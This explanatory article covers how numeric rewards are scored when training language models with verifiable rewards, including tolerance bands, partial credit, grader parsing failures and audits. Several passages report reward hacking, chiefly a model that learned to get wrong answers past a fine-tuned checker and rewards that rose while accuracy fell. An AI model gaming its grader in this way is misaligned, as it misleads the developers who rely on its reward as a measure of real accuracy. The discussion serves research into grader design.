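# Tolerance bands and partial credit in training language models on numeric tasks

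## What are tolerance bands and partial credit, and how does a numeric reward train a model?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts the same problem several times, the program scores each attempt, and an update to the model makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers apply it mostly to mathematics and code, usually late in training, once the model can already write fluent text.

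When the correct answer is a number, the designer has to decide how to score answers that are close but not exact. The program can require the exact value, accept anything within a range around it (a tolerance band), or give partial credit, a score between zero and full marks that shrinks as the error grows. Each option takes only a few lines of code, but every update to the model depends on the scores that code returns.

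### A training step

A training step begins with a prompt, such as a word problem, and a reference answer that the model does not see. The model writes a group of attempts. It picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts reason differently and often end in different numbers. A program called the grader extracts the final answer from each attempt, compares it with the reference and returns a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely.

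The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the method common. *DeepSeek-R1* is the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Both projects used simple rewards. For grade-school word problems, the *Tulu 3* grader took the last number in the response and returned 10 if it matched the reference and 0 if it didn't. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step, with 16 attempts at each. Its accuracy reward depended only on the final answer, and a separate reward was given for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. An attempt that reaches the right number through bad reasoning therefore gets the same accuracy reward as one that reasons correctly.

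DeepSeek's training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. The older algorithm that *Tulu 3* used, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the average reward of the group as its baseline. Each attempt gets a group-relative advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

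Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in the group. The same $A_i$ applies to every token of the attempt. The update makes those tokens more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The full algorithm also clips the update to keep one step from changing the model too much, and adds a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model.

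Suppose the model makes eight attempts, each rewarded 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is +2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no learning signal.

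Under this formula, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the advantages, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them either. Only the relative spacing of rewards within a group matters, and partial credit changes that spacing. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Some developers leave out the division for this or other reasons. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing, as do Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) in *Aryabhata 2*, a model for Indian entrance examinations in science and engineering. The absolute size of the reward then matters again.

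### Four reward shapes

Write $x$ for the model's number, $y$ for the reference and $R$ for the reward. An exact-match reward is

$$R = 1 \text{ if } x = y, \text{ otherwise } 0,$$

where the comparison comes after normalisation, the step that strips formatting and should turn "1/2" and "0.5" into the same value (real graders sometimes miss such matches). Binary rewards of this kind are the standard in the field, though they suit fewer problems than one might think. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data had a single-term numeric answer that rules could verify.

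A tolerance band keeps the binary reward but widens the target. The band can have a fixed width $\delta$ or a width proportional to the reference:

$$\text{absolute: } R = 1 \text{ if } |x - y| \le \delta, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$\text{relative: } R = 1 \text{ if } |x - y| \le \varepsilon |y|, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

When the reference answer is 100, an absolute band of 5 and a relative band of 5% accept the same answers. At 10,000, the relative band allows an error of 500 in either direction. At 0.02, the absolute band accepts anything from −4.98 to 5.02, which is too wide to be a useful test, while the relative band allows an error of only 0.001.

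Neither an absolute nor a relative tolerance works well for all numbers, so graders often combine them. Rastogi and colleagues accept a numeric answer when $|x - y| \le \max(0.01 \cdot \max(|x|,|y|),\ 0.01)$, so the tolerance is about 1% for large numbers and never less than 0.01. When the reference is 0.05, that minimum allows any answer between 0.04 and 0.06, an error of up to 20%. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) describes a similar check, which requires the smaller of the absolute and relative errors to be below a tolerance. In both designs, an answer needs to pass only the more lenient of the two tests.

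The usual complaint about all of these is that they throw information away. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025), which trains models to estimate values from charts, argues that a binary reward cannot separate a near miss from a completely wrong answer. Partial credit can. In a tiered reward it comes in steps. With one intermediate step worth $c$, and $e = |x-y|/|y|$ for the relative error,

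$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x = y \\ c & \text{if } 0 < e \le \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (Chawla, Salvi and Baidya, 2026) used such a reward on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A correct answer earned 4.0 points, a wrong answer within 10% of the correct value earned 1.5, and a missing or unreadable answer lost 0.5. The total reward also included up to 3.5 points for tags, layout and visible calculation steps. A fully formatted wrong answer within 10% therefore works out to 5.0 points, more than the 4.1 for a correct answer with no tags or step markers.

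A smooth reward falls continuously with the error. Two examples are

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e} \qquad \text{and} \qquad R = \exp(-e/T),$$

where $T$ sets how fast the second curve drops. The first comes from Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, a method for training small models with help from larger ones. They replace the denominator of $e$ with 1 when the reference is smaller than that, and they multiply the partial credit by a separate weight so that they can pay a correct answer differently. The second comes from Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, who train models to write programs that solve the equations of heat flow, fluids and similar systems. There $e$ measures the error over a whole computed solution, but the formula works equally well for one number.

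Here is how the shapes score answers of 97 and 60 when the reference is 100. The band widths of 5 and 5%, and the value of $T$, are examples.

| Reward | Setting | Score for 97 | Score for 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute band | within 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Relative band | within 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Combined band, Rastogi and colleagues | about 1%, at least 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiered, Chawla and colleagues | within 10% | 1.5 out of 4.0 | 0 |
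| Smooth, Jha and Kumar | $1/(1+e)$, before weighting | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Smooth, Cai and colleagues | $\exp(-e/T)$ with $T = 0.05$ | 0.55 | below 0.001 |

The two smooth rewards give very different scores to an answer of 60. Under the first, even an answer of 0 would get half the available partial credit, so smoothness alone is little guide to how lenient a reward is.

Designers also combine these shapes. *World2VLM* (2026), which trains models to infer movements from images, gives full numeric credit for small errors, linearly less for larger ones, and none beyond a cutoff. The model earns numeric credit only if it also gets the type and direction of the movement right. A reward can also have no lower limit. If the correct answer is 100, the negative squared error, $R = -(x-y)^2$, gives 97 a score of −9 and 60 a score of −1,600.

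Cai and colleagues offer a way to see bands and smooth rewards as one family. Suppose the designer does not know how wide the band should be and draws the tolerance at random for each check. The smooth reward is then the probability that the answer passes. If the tolerance follows an exponential distribution with mean $T$, that probability is exactly $\exp(-e/T)$. The other shapes can be read the same way. Apart from its penalty for missing answers, the tiered reward of Chawla and colleagues is proportional to the average score from a grader that requires an exact match 62.5% of the time and allows a 10% error the rest of the time. The curve $1/(1+e)$ corresponds to a designer who is much less certain about the tolerance, with half of all draws exceeding 100% of the reference. Partial credit therefore involves a judgement about tolerance, as a band does, but spreads it over many widths.

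### Derivation tasks and estimation tasks

Whether an answer of 97 should earn any credit when the correct answer is 100 depends on the question. Suppose a problem asks for the number that leaves 75 when a quarter of it is subtracted. Anyone can confirm by substitution that the answer is 100, since 97 leaves 72.75. This is a derivation task, meaning that the answer follows from the information given and a competent solver can be certain of it. *DeepSeek-R1* limited its mathematical accuracy reward to problems of this kind, which it describes as problems "with deterministic results".

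Now suppose the question is how much of a compound dissolves in water, the solver knows only the compound's structure, and the reference is 100 milligrams per litre. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) trained language models on questions of this type in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*. The model reads a text string that encodes a molecule and predicts the logarithm of its solubility. With the negative squared error as reward, the model's typical error on unfamiliar molecules was 0.88 log units, a factor of about 7.5.

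Much of that error may be impossible to remove. Attia, Burns and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven organic solubility prediction at the limit of aleatoric uncertainty*, collected evidence on how much laboratories differ when they measure the same compound's solubility in water. Differences of a factor of 3 to 10 are not unusual. For one set of 411 compounds, the average standard deviation between laboratories was 0.58 log units, nearly a factor of 4. The gap between 97 and 100, about 0.013 log units, is negligible by comparison. Solubility prediction is an estimation task, which means that even an ideal solver would be uncertain of the answer with the information given.

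The definition depends on an ideal solver, so the algebra problem is still a derivation even though a small model may be very unsure of the answer. Most scientific computation is also derivation. The equations that Cai and colleagues use determine the solution, although the reference answer is a numerical approximation with some error. A band on such a task allows for rounding and for differences between valid methods. On an estimation task, the band usually has to be much wider because it must allow for what nobody can know from the prompt.

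### Two ways for a grader to be wrong

A false acceptance occurs when a grader rewards an answer that the designer would call wrong, such as 97 on the algebra problem under a 5% band. A false rejection occurs when the grader rejects an answer that the designer would call right. Failing 97 on the solubility question under an exact-match grader is a false rejection, at least if the designer wanted to reward good estimates.

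Gupta and Joshi put this formally, under the names false positive and false negative. Let $r^*$ be the reward the designer intends and $\tilde r$ the reward the grader returns, both 0 or 1. The two error rates are

$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1).$$

If grading errors are random, a correct attempt receives an average reward of $1 - \rho^-$ and a wrong one receives $\rho^+$, where $\rho^-$ is the false rejection rate and $\rho^+$ is the false acceptance rate. The gap that training can use therefore shrinks from 1 to $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. With 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, the gap is 0.7.

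A tolerance band's errors are systematic, though, because it accepts every wrong answer that falls inside it. Gupta and Joshi stress that a model can learn to trigger errors that depend on some property of the response. Widening the band reduces false rejections but increases these false acceptances. Partial credit makes this tradeoff less severe, since a near miss on the algebra problem then earns only a fraction of the undeserved reward.

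### What the shape could change

The shape of the reward most directly affects the model's answer. When a model is unsure, the number with the highest expected reward may differ between a narrow band and a smooth curve.

The shape of the reward also affects how many groups provide any learning signal. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) analyses a physics-training run in which 29.9% of groups had no differences in reward when only the final outcome counted. Adding a graded check of the solution cut this to 9.3%. The check gave credit for passing assertions about the solution, so this result is only indirect evidence for credit based on numerical closeness.

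Extra reward signal doesn't help if it steers the model away from accurate answers. In *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to training on a small budget, Verma (2026) reports a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A generous tolerance might give a model another way to raise its reward without becoming more accurate. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists two side effects of RLVR in general: a reduced tendency to abstain and poor calibration, meaning stated confidence that doesn't match how often the model is right. A tolerance band could plausibly make either one better or worse.

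Cai and colleagues trained models with a smooth reward, and the models improved on some equations they had not seen in training. It is less clear that a model trained to land within 5% will still give the exact answer when a stricter grader requires it.

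## How does a grader decide that two numbers match?

Suppose the reference answer to a problem is 600/7 and a model ends its solution with 85.71. The fraction equals 85.714285..., so the model has rounded a correct result to two decimal places. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this pair as an example of a correct answer that a grader may reject. Whether the answer earns the reward depends on several small programming decisions, most of which concern reading text rather than comparing numbers.

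### One answer, step by step

The grader first has to find the answer in a solution that may run to thousands of words. Developers usually ask the model to put its final answer in `\boxed{}`, a command from LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing graders, recommends reading the last box, because earlier ones may hold intermediate results. It also recommends counting braces to find where the box ends, because an answer such as a fraction can contain braces too. A pattern that stops at the first closing brace would cut `\boxed{\frac{600}{7}}` down to `\frac{600`.

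Taking the last number in the response, as the *Tulu 3* grader did, is easier but can pick the wrong number. If the solution ends "85.71, rounded to 2 decimal places", the grader extracts 2 instead of 85.71. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

The grader then normalises both strings by removing spaces and mathematical delimiters. If they are now identical, it can stop and return 1. In this example they still differ, because one is a decimal and the other is a fraction.

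The numeric comparison converts both strings to floating-point numbers, the computer's approximate format for decimals, and checks whether the difference is small enough. NVIDIA's sample code allows a relative error of one in a million or an absolute error of one millionth, whichever is more lenient. For a reference of 600/7, or about 85.714286, the limit is about 0.000086. The answer 85.7143 is within it, but 85.71 is off by 0.0043, fifty times the limit. If normalisation has not already turned the fraction into a decimal, Python's standard conversion fails on "600/7" and the sample code reports a mismatch even for 85.7143.

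A symbolic comparison can match equivalent fractions, such as 600/7 and 1200/14. Libraries such as Hugging Face's Math-Verify parse both answers into mathematical expressions and use algebra to test whether they are equal, so a grader can also recognise that $x(x+1)$ and $x^2+x$ are the same. A purely symbolic check would still reject 85.71 as a match for 600/7, because 8571/100 is a different number.

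Algebraic simplification can be slow, and some expressions make it hang. NVIDIA therefore recommends a time limit, and runs the check in a separate process that the grader can kill. It also advises developers to record parsing failures separately from real mismatches. However, according to OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for the company's grading tools, a custom grader can run for up to two minutes and scores 0 if it raises an error, so the model gets the same reward for an unreadable answer as for a wrong one.

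The grader in *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026), a method for training with few attempts per problem, also gives 0 when it cannot parse the model's answer. If it cannot parse the reference, it gives every attempt a reward of 1. This does no damage because identical rewards leave no learning signal.

### Why a grader needs a tolerance

A grader needs a tolerance band partly because the reference answer is often rounded. *SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) contains 869 problems from college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics, with answers stored to three decimal places. It stores $\sqrt{2}/\pi$ as 0.450, although the value is closer to 0.45016. An answer of 0.45016 differs from the reference by about 0.04%, so a relative tolerance of 0.01% would reject it even though it is more accurate than the reference. The band has to be at least wide enough to cover the rounding in the reference.

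Rounded constants cause somewhat larger differences. Using 9.8 instead of 9.81 metres per second squared for gravity changes a result proportional to it by 0.1%, and using 3.14 for $\pi$ changes it by 0.05%. Floating-point error is usually far smaller. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 on a computer typically gives 0.30000000000000004, an error of about two parts in ten quadrillion, though errors can build up over a long computation. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a study of how grader errors affect training, also mentions two physical sources of error, limited measurement precision and sensor noise. These sources of error differ by many orders of magnitude, so no single tolerance suits all of them.

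The size of the reference matters too. This table shows the error that two typical tolerances allow.

| Reference | Relative tolerance of 0.01% | Absolute tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| $2.10 \times 10^{-16}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{-20}$ | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

When the reference answer is zero, a relative band accepts only an exact match, because any percentage of zero is zero. A program that computes the sine of $\pi$ usually returns about $1.2 \times 10^{-16}$ instead of 0, and that answer would fail. A grader that divides by the reference to get the relative error may crash.

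A minimum absolute tolerance, like the one Rastogi and colleagues use, works when the reference is zero but is far too lenient when the reference is tiny. In one SciBench problem, the correct ratio of the energies that a body at 298 kelvin emits at two wavelengths is $2.10 \times 10^{-16}$. GPT-4 answered $4.39 \times 10^{-16}$, about twice the correct value. NVIDIA's sample rule would accept this answer, and would also accept 0, because both differ from the reference by far less than one millionth. Wang and colleagues treat the power of ten as part of the unit to avoid numerical overflow. This leaves 2.10 as the number to compare, which also keeps the tolerance meaningful.

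### An audit of four graders

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four open-source graders on 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from mathematics datasets. Xin rewrote each reference in ways that keep its meaning, for example by adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal, and submitted the result as if it were a model's answer. Any rejection of these rewrites is therefore a false rejection, and no human judge is needed. Other rewrites changed the meaning, for example by adding 1, so any acceptance of those is a false acceptance. In total, 43 kinds of rewriting produced 307,420 verdicts.

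| Grader | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser based on DeepSeekMath's | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic checks | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

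Xin scored each grader only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle, so the number of test cases ranges from 22,953 to 31,266 and the scores are not strictly comparable. Both Math-Verify settings accept the LaTeX for one half but reject the same LaTeX followed by a full stop. The two settings give different verdicts on 49.9% of equivalent pairs, so changing one option may noticeably change the training reward. Hugging Face had reported that about 94% of reference answers pass when compared with themselves, and blamed LaTeX parsing for the rest. Xin's results suggest that much of the problem is simple text cleaning.

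The cascade accepted every equivalent answer it judged, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers because its parser failed. If a training system scores these errors as zero, they have the same effect on the model as false rejections.

The cascade was also the only grader that accepted answers that were off by one. Its relative tolerance is 1 in 10,000. For a reference of 10,000 and an answer of 10,001, the relative error is

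$$\frac{|10{,}001 - 10{,}000|}{10{,}000} = 0.0001,$$

which is exactly the tolerance, so the answer passes. For a reference of 9,999 and an answer of 10,000, the error is 1/9,999, or about 0.00010001, and the answer fails. Xin found the same sharp boundary in the data. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers for references below 10,000, and accepted all 206 for references of 10,000 or more. The average false acceptance rate, 16.0%, says little about either group. It mostly reflects how many large numbers were in the test set.

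This tolerance accepts larger errors when the reference answer is larger. For example, there are 40,320 ways to arrange eight books on a shelf, and the grader would accept any whole number from 40,316 to 40,324. The usual reasons for a tolerance don't apply here, because a count involves no measurement or rounding. Accepting nearby numbers also hides off-by-one errors, which are common in counting problems. The 1% band that Rastogi and colleagues use accepts these errors when the reference answer is about 100 or more.

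Requiring an exact match for whole-number references works when they are counts, but not when they are rounded measurements. A reference of "10,000" could be either, so whoever builds the dataset has to record which one it is.

Xin measured error rates on constructed answers and did not train a model, so the audit does not show how often real models write answers in these forms or learn to exploit the false acceptances.

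### What false rejections cost in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based graders on model-written answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o to label each answer as correct or not, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the graders accepted were correct. But the graders rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on Skywork-OR1, one of the harder datasets. By the formula in the previous section, a 14% false rejection rate with almost no false acceptances shrinks the average reward gap between correct and wrong attempts from 1 to about 0.86.

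Rule-based graders reject correct answers more often as models improve, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to parse. The error rate is also higher outside mathematics. On a general science dataset, the graders rejected more than 40% of correct answers. Units are one difficulty, since a grader may not treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as equal.

To fix this, Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck every rejected answer. They then trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B with and without the extra check. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 57.3% with it and 55.0% without it. The gain was only half a point on grade-school problems (from 92.8% to 93.3%), but about five points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (from 15.3% to 20.4%). On general science the gain was 3.6 points, larger than the mathematics average. The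 mathematics figures compare the best checkpoint of each run, so differences of a point or two on a single test may not mean much. The check added 25.7% to the training time. It can also accept wrong answers, and in one run the model learned to get wrong answers past a checker that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned for the job.

Xu and colleagues report that 38.5% of 226,000 answers that a rule-based grader had rejected were correct. This is compatible with the 14% figure, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. If a model is right 82% of the time, and the grader rejects 14% of its correct answers and all of its wrong ones, about 39% of the rejected answers will be correct.

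The most common causes in their data were words in the answer, formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. A wider tolerance would fix none of these. It would help with some rounding differences, but it might have to be very wide. In one of their examples, accepting an answer of 1.3% for a reference of 1.27% requires a relative tolerance of at least 2.4%, and a strict examiner might still mark that answer wrong.

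These rejections can wipe out the learning signal on a problem. Early in one training run, the grader found no correct attempt on 50% of the problems, but re-checking the answers with language models lowered that share to 35%. On the other 15% of problems, at least one attempt was correct but every attempt scored 0, so the model learned nothing from them. False rejections also tend to occur together. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between grading failures across eight attempts at the same problem. An awkwardly written reference answer would produce this pattern if it made the grader fail every time, although shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

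Xu and colleagues trained a small checker, TinyV, to re-examine answers that the rule-based grader had rejected. Using it in training took about 6% more resources. Qwen2.5-7B trained with TinyV averaged 54.46% on four tests, compared with 51.82% when trained with the rule-based grader alone. Almost all of that gain came from one test, which they had built from problems with hard-to-grade answers. Accuracy on it rose from 58.64% to 68.68%, while the average of the other three rose only from 49.5% to 49.7%. A version of the model specialised in mathematics improved more on those three, from 55.3% to 56.9%. The training problems were also ones the rule-based grader was known to get wrong. The experiment is good evidence that false rejections hurt training when answers are awkward to write, but weaker evidence that they matter much when the answer is a plain number.

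Other work also suggests that models can tolerate a fair amount of grading error if it is random. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions.

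### What NVIDIA and OpenAI recommend

NVIDIA advises developers to use the narrowest rule that accepts every valid answer. They should try an exact match first, then normalised text, then a numeric tolerance, then symbolic equivalence. A continuous score comes last, and only for tasks where correctness is naturally a matter of degree. Tolerances should come "from the task's units and expected numerical precision, not as a universal constant". NVIDIA also recommends testing each grader on near misses that it must reject. This would have exposed the off-by-one problem in Xin's audit if one of the test cases was at least 10,000.

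OpenAI recommends the opposite: "Produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp." It argues that a gradual score gives training more information about which changes help. The two recommendations partly address different tasks, since OpenAI's covers essays and other open-ended text, while NVIDIA's covers answers that a program can check. However, they conflict directly for a derivation task with a numeric answer, and neither guide reports an experiment that would show which approach is better.

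A smooth score also needs the right measure of closeness. OpenAI's tools include several text-similarity scores, but these work badly on numbers. Under a standard measure that counts matching characters, "100" and "900" are 67% similar, while "100" and "99" are 0% similar. A language model can also assign the credit. OpenAI's sample grader asks a model to give 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for an answer "somewhat similar in meaning" and 0 otherwise, and the sample test compares an answer of 0.9 with a reference of 1.0. This is a tiered reward, but the grader doesn't define how close a number must be to earn 0.5.

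OpenAI is retiring these tools. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation platform, including the graders. Existing customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

Partial credit can also reward the form of an answer instead of its accuracy. On grade-school problems, Kim gives 2.0 points if the extracted answer matches the reference string exactly and 1.5 for the same number written differently, such as "18.0" for "18". Any other number gets 0, however close. These values come from the paper's appendix, while the main text describes the levels as 0, 1 and 2. The scheme seems a sensible compromise between rejecting unusual formats and giving them full credit.

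With group-relative advantages, though, an unusual format can be penalized as heavily as a wrong answer. Suppose three attempts earn 2.0 and the fourth earns 1.5 because of its format. Under the standard formula, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73. It would get the same advantage if its answer were wrong and it earned 0, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Kim uses the same reward in both arms of each comparison, so the results don't show whether this kind of partial credit helps.

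### Tolerances in scientific and medical benchmarks

Test sets for scientific calculation need the same decisions, and developers sometimes train on them too. In *MedCalc-Bench*, Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) ask models to read a patient's notes and compute one of 55 clinical quantities. They chose the grading rule by type of output. Laboratory values, physical measurements and drug dosage conversions must be within 5% of the reference. Dates and scores that add up points for symptoms or risk factors must match exactly. By their dataset counts, the 5% band applies to 607 of the 1,047 test cases.

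Matching the rule to the output avoids the off-by-one problem for scores and dates. But these are derivation tasks, and the 5% band is far wider than rounding the final answer requires. One of the calculators estimates kidney function with a formula that raises the blood creatinine level to the power −1.154 and the patient's age to the power −0.203. Rounding a creatinine level of 1.27 to 1.3 before the calculation changes the result by 2.7%, which a designer might reasonably want to forgive. Misreading the age as 70 instead of 60 changes the result by 3.1%. The band accepts both answers, even though the benchmark is meant to test whether a model reads the notes correctly, among other skills.

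*SciIF* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems with explicit instructions, is stricter. It requires exactly four significant figures, unless the reference includes a range or tolerance, which the grader then uses instead. Four figures give a relative precision of about 0.05% for a number like 1.000 and 0.005% for one like 9.999. Including a tolerance in the reference fits NVIDIA's advice, because the person who writes the problem is best placed to know how precise the answer can be.

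Adjusting the tolerance can't fix a wrong reference answer. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) describes a SciBench problem that gives the probability of event A as 0.8, of B as 0.5, and of at least one of them as 0.9. The probability of both is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.4. The model gave this answer, but the reference is 0.9.

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) cites audits of MedCalc-Bench that found many of the original reference answers to be wrong, ambiguous or impossible to compute from the patient notes. A corrected version now exists, but *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) lists models trained with verifiable rewards on the original dataset, so some of the errors probably affected the training rewards.

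Other SciBench problems leave out information the solver needs. One depends on how much a refrigerant's temperature changes as it expands but doesn't give that value, which varies widely between refrigerants. A solver who doesn't know the value has to estimate it, but the grader still treats the problem as a derivation.

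## What answer does each reward favour when the model is unsure?

A model that has to guess a missing value must still give a single number. Suppose its working suggests that the answer is 100, 140, 150 or 160, with 100 the most likely. It could answer 100, a number close to the other three, or a compromise between all four. The answer with the highest average reward depends on how the grader scores near misses.

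Statisticians have studied the same problem for human forecasters. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, sets out the basic rule, which is to report the number with the best expected score. For a reward, where higher is better, this means

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_y p(y)\, R(x, y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the reference is $y$. For many common scores, $x^*$ is a familiar summary of these probabilities, such as their mean or median. Gneiting's complaint is that people ask for a "best" forecast without naming the score, so forecasters can't know which summary to give. Gneiting would prefer forecasts that state a whole distribution, but the graders considered here accept only one number.

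The rule applies to a language model even if it has no beliefs in the human sense. Take all the training problems that the model cannot tell apart, and let $p(y)$ be the share of them whose answer is $y$. A model that answers $x$ on all of them earns the average reward in the formula, so training that maximises reward pushes it towards $x^*$. In the rest of this section, "the model's beliefs" means these shares.

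### Four rewards applied to the same beliefs

Let the probabilities be 35% for 100, 25% for 140, 22% for 150 and 18% for 160.

Under exact match, an answer's expected reward is the probability that it is right, so the best answer is the mode, the most likely value, which is 100. Always answering 100 earns the reward 35% of the time, while sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities earns it only 26.6% of the time. Training therefore favours giving the same answer every time.

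Under a tolerance band of half-width $\delta$, an answer of $x$ earns the reward whenever the reference lies between $x - \delta$ and $x + \delta$. Its expected reward is the probability of that interval:

$$E[R] = P(x - \delta \le Y \le x + \delta),$$

where $Y$ stands for the unknown reference. The best answer is the midpoint of the interval of length $2\delta$ that holds the most probability, which statisticians call the modal interval. With a band of 10 either way, that interval runs from 140 to 160 and holds 65% of the probability. The best answer is 150, even though the model thinks 100 is more likely than 150.

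If the reward is the negative absolute error, $R = -|x - y|$, raising the answer by a small step increases the reward if the reference is above the answer and reduces it by the same amount otherwise. Raising the answer therefore increases the expected reward as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, so the best answer is the median. Here, 65% of the probability lies above 100 but only 40% lies above 140, so the best answer is 140.

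With the negative squared error, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$E[(x - Y)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (x - \operatorname{mean}(Y))^2.$$

The model's answer affects only the second part, which is zero when the answer equals the mean. Here the mean is 0.35 × 100 + 0.25 × 140 + 0.22 × 150 + 0.18 × 160 = 131.8, a value to which the model assigns zero probability.

This table shows how the four answers do under each reward.

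| Answer | Chance of an exact match | Chance of landing within 10 | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35% | 35% | 31.8 | 1,598 |
| 131.8 | 0% | 25% | 22.3 | 587 |
| 140 | 25% | 47% | 19.8 | 654 |
| 150 | 22% | 65% | 21.8 | 918 |

Each answer is the best in one column. The mean is the worst of the four under both exact match and the band, so a model trained on squared error could score poorly on a benchmark that requires exact answers.

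The best answer also depends on the width of the band and can jump as the band widens. It stays at 100 until the half-width reaches 5, when it becomes 145, which covers both 140 and 150 and passes 47% of the time. At a half-width of 10, the best answer is 150. At 25 it drops to 125, which covers everything except 160 and passes 82% of the time. At 30, an answer of 130 always passes. In this example, none of 145, 125 and 130 can be the true value.

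Many scores make the mean the best answer. Squared error is the best known, and Gneiting describes the whole family. By contrast, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) prove in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that the flat band is essentially the only score for which the midpoint of the modal interval is always the best answer. Other scores with this property differ from it only by a scaling factor or by a term that the answer cannot affect. So if a designer modifies a flat band to give partial credit for closeness, the best answer must change for at least some beliefs.

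### When the choice makes no difference

These differences arise only when the model's beliefs are lopsided or have several peaks. When beliefs are symmetric and have one peak, like a bell curve, the mean, median and mode coincide. Gneiting cites a result by the economist Clive Granger that this shared value is then the best answer under any score that depends only on the size of the error and is best when the error is zero. For example, a fixed-width band, absolute error and squared error on the logarithm of a compound's solubility all favour the same answer if the model's beliefs about that logarithm follow a bell curve.

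This suggests that the choice matters most for derivation tasks that the model cannot reliably solve. A model that is unsure which of two formulas applies has two separate candidate answers, and there may be no plausible answers between them. Beliefs about a physical quantity that the prompt doesn't determine are more likely to form a single smooth hump, though it may be lopsided.

### What a model answers by default

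Language models already tend to give the answer that exact-match scoring favours when they generate text in the usual way. *TRACT* (2025), a method for training models to grade text, and *RELISH* (2026), a method for predicting numbers, both start from this observation. Choosing the most probable string is best if only an exact match counts, but to minimise squared error the model should report the mean of its predictions.

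*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) describes a method that samples several answers from the model and computes the summary that suits the metric, which for squared error is their average. A designer who wants the mean can therefore get it without retraining the model or changing the training reward.

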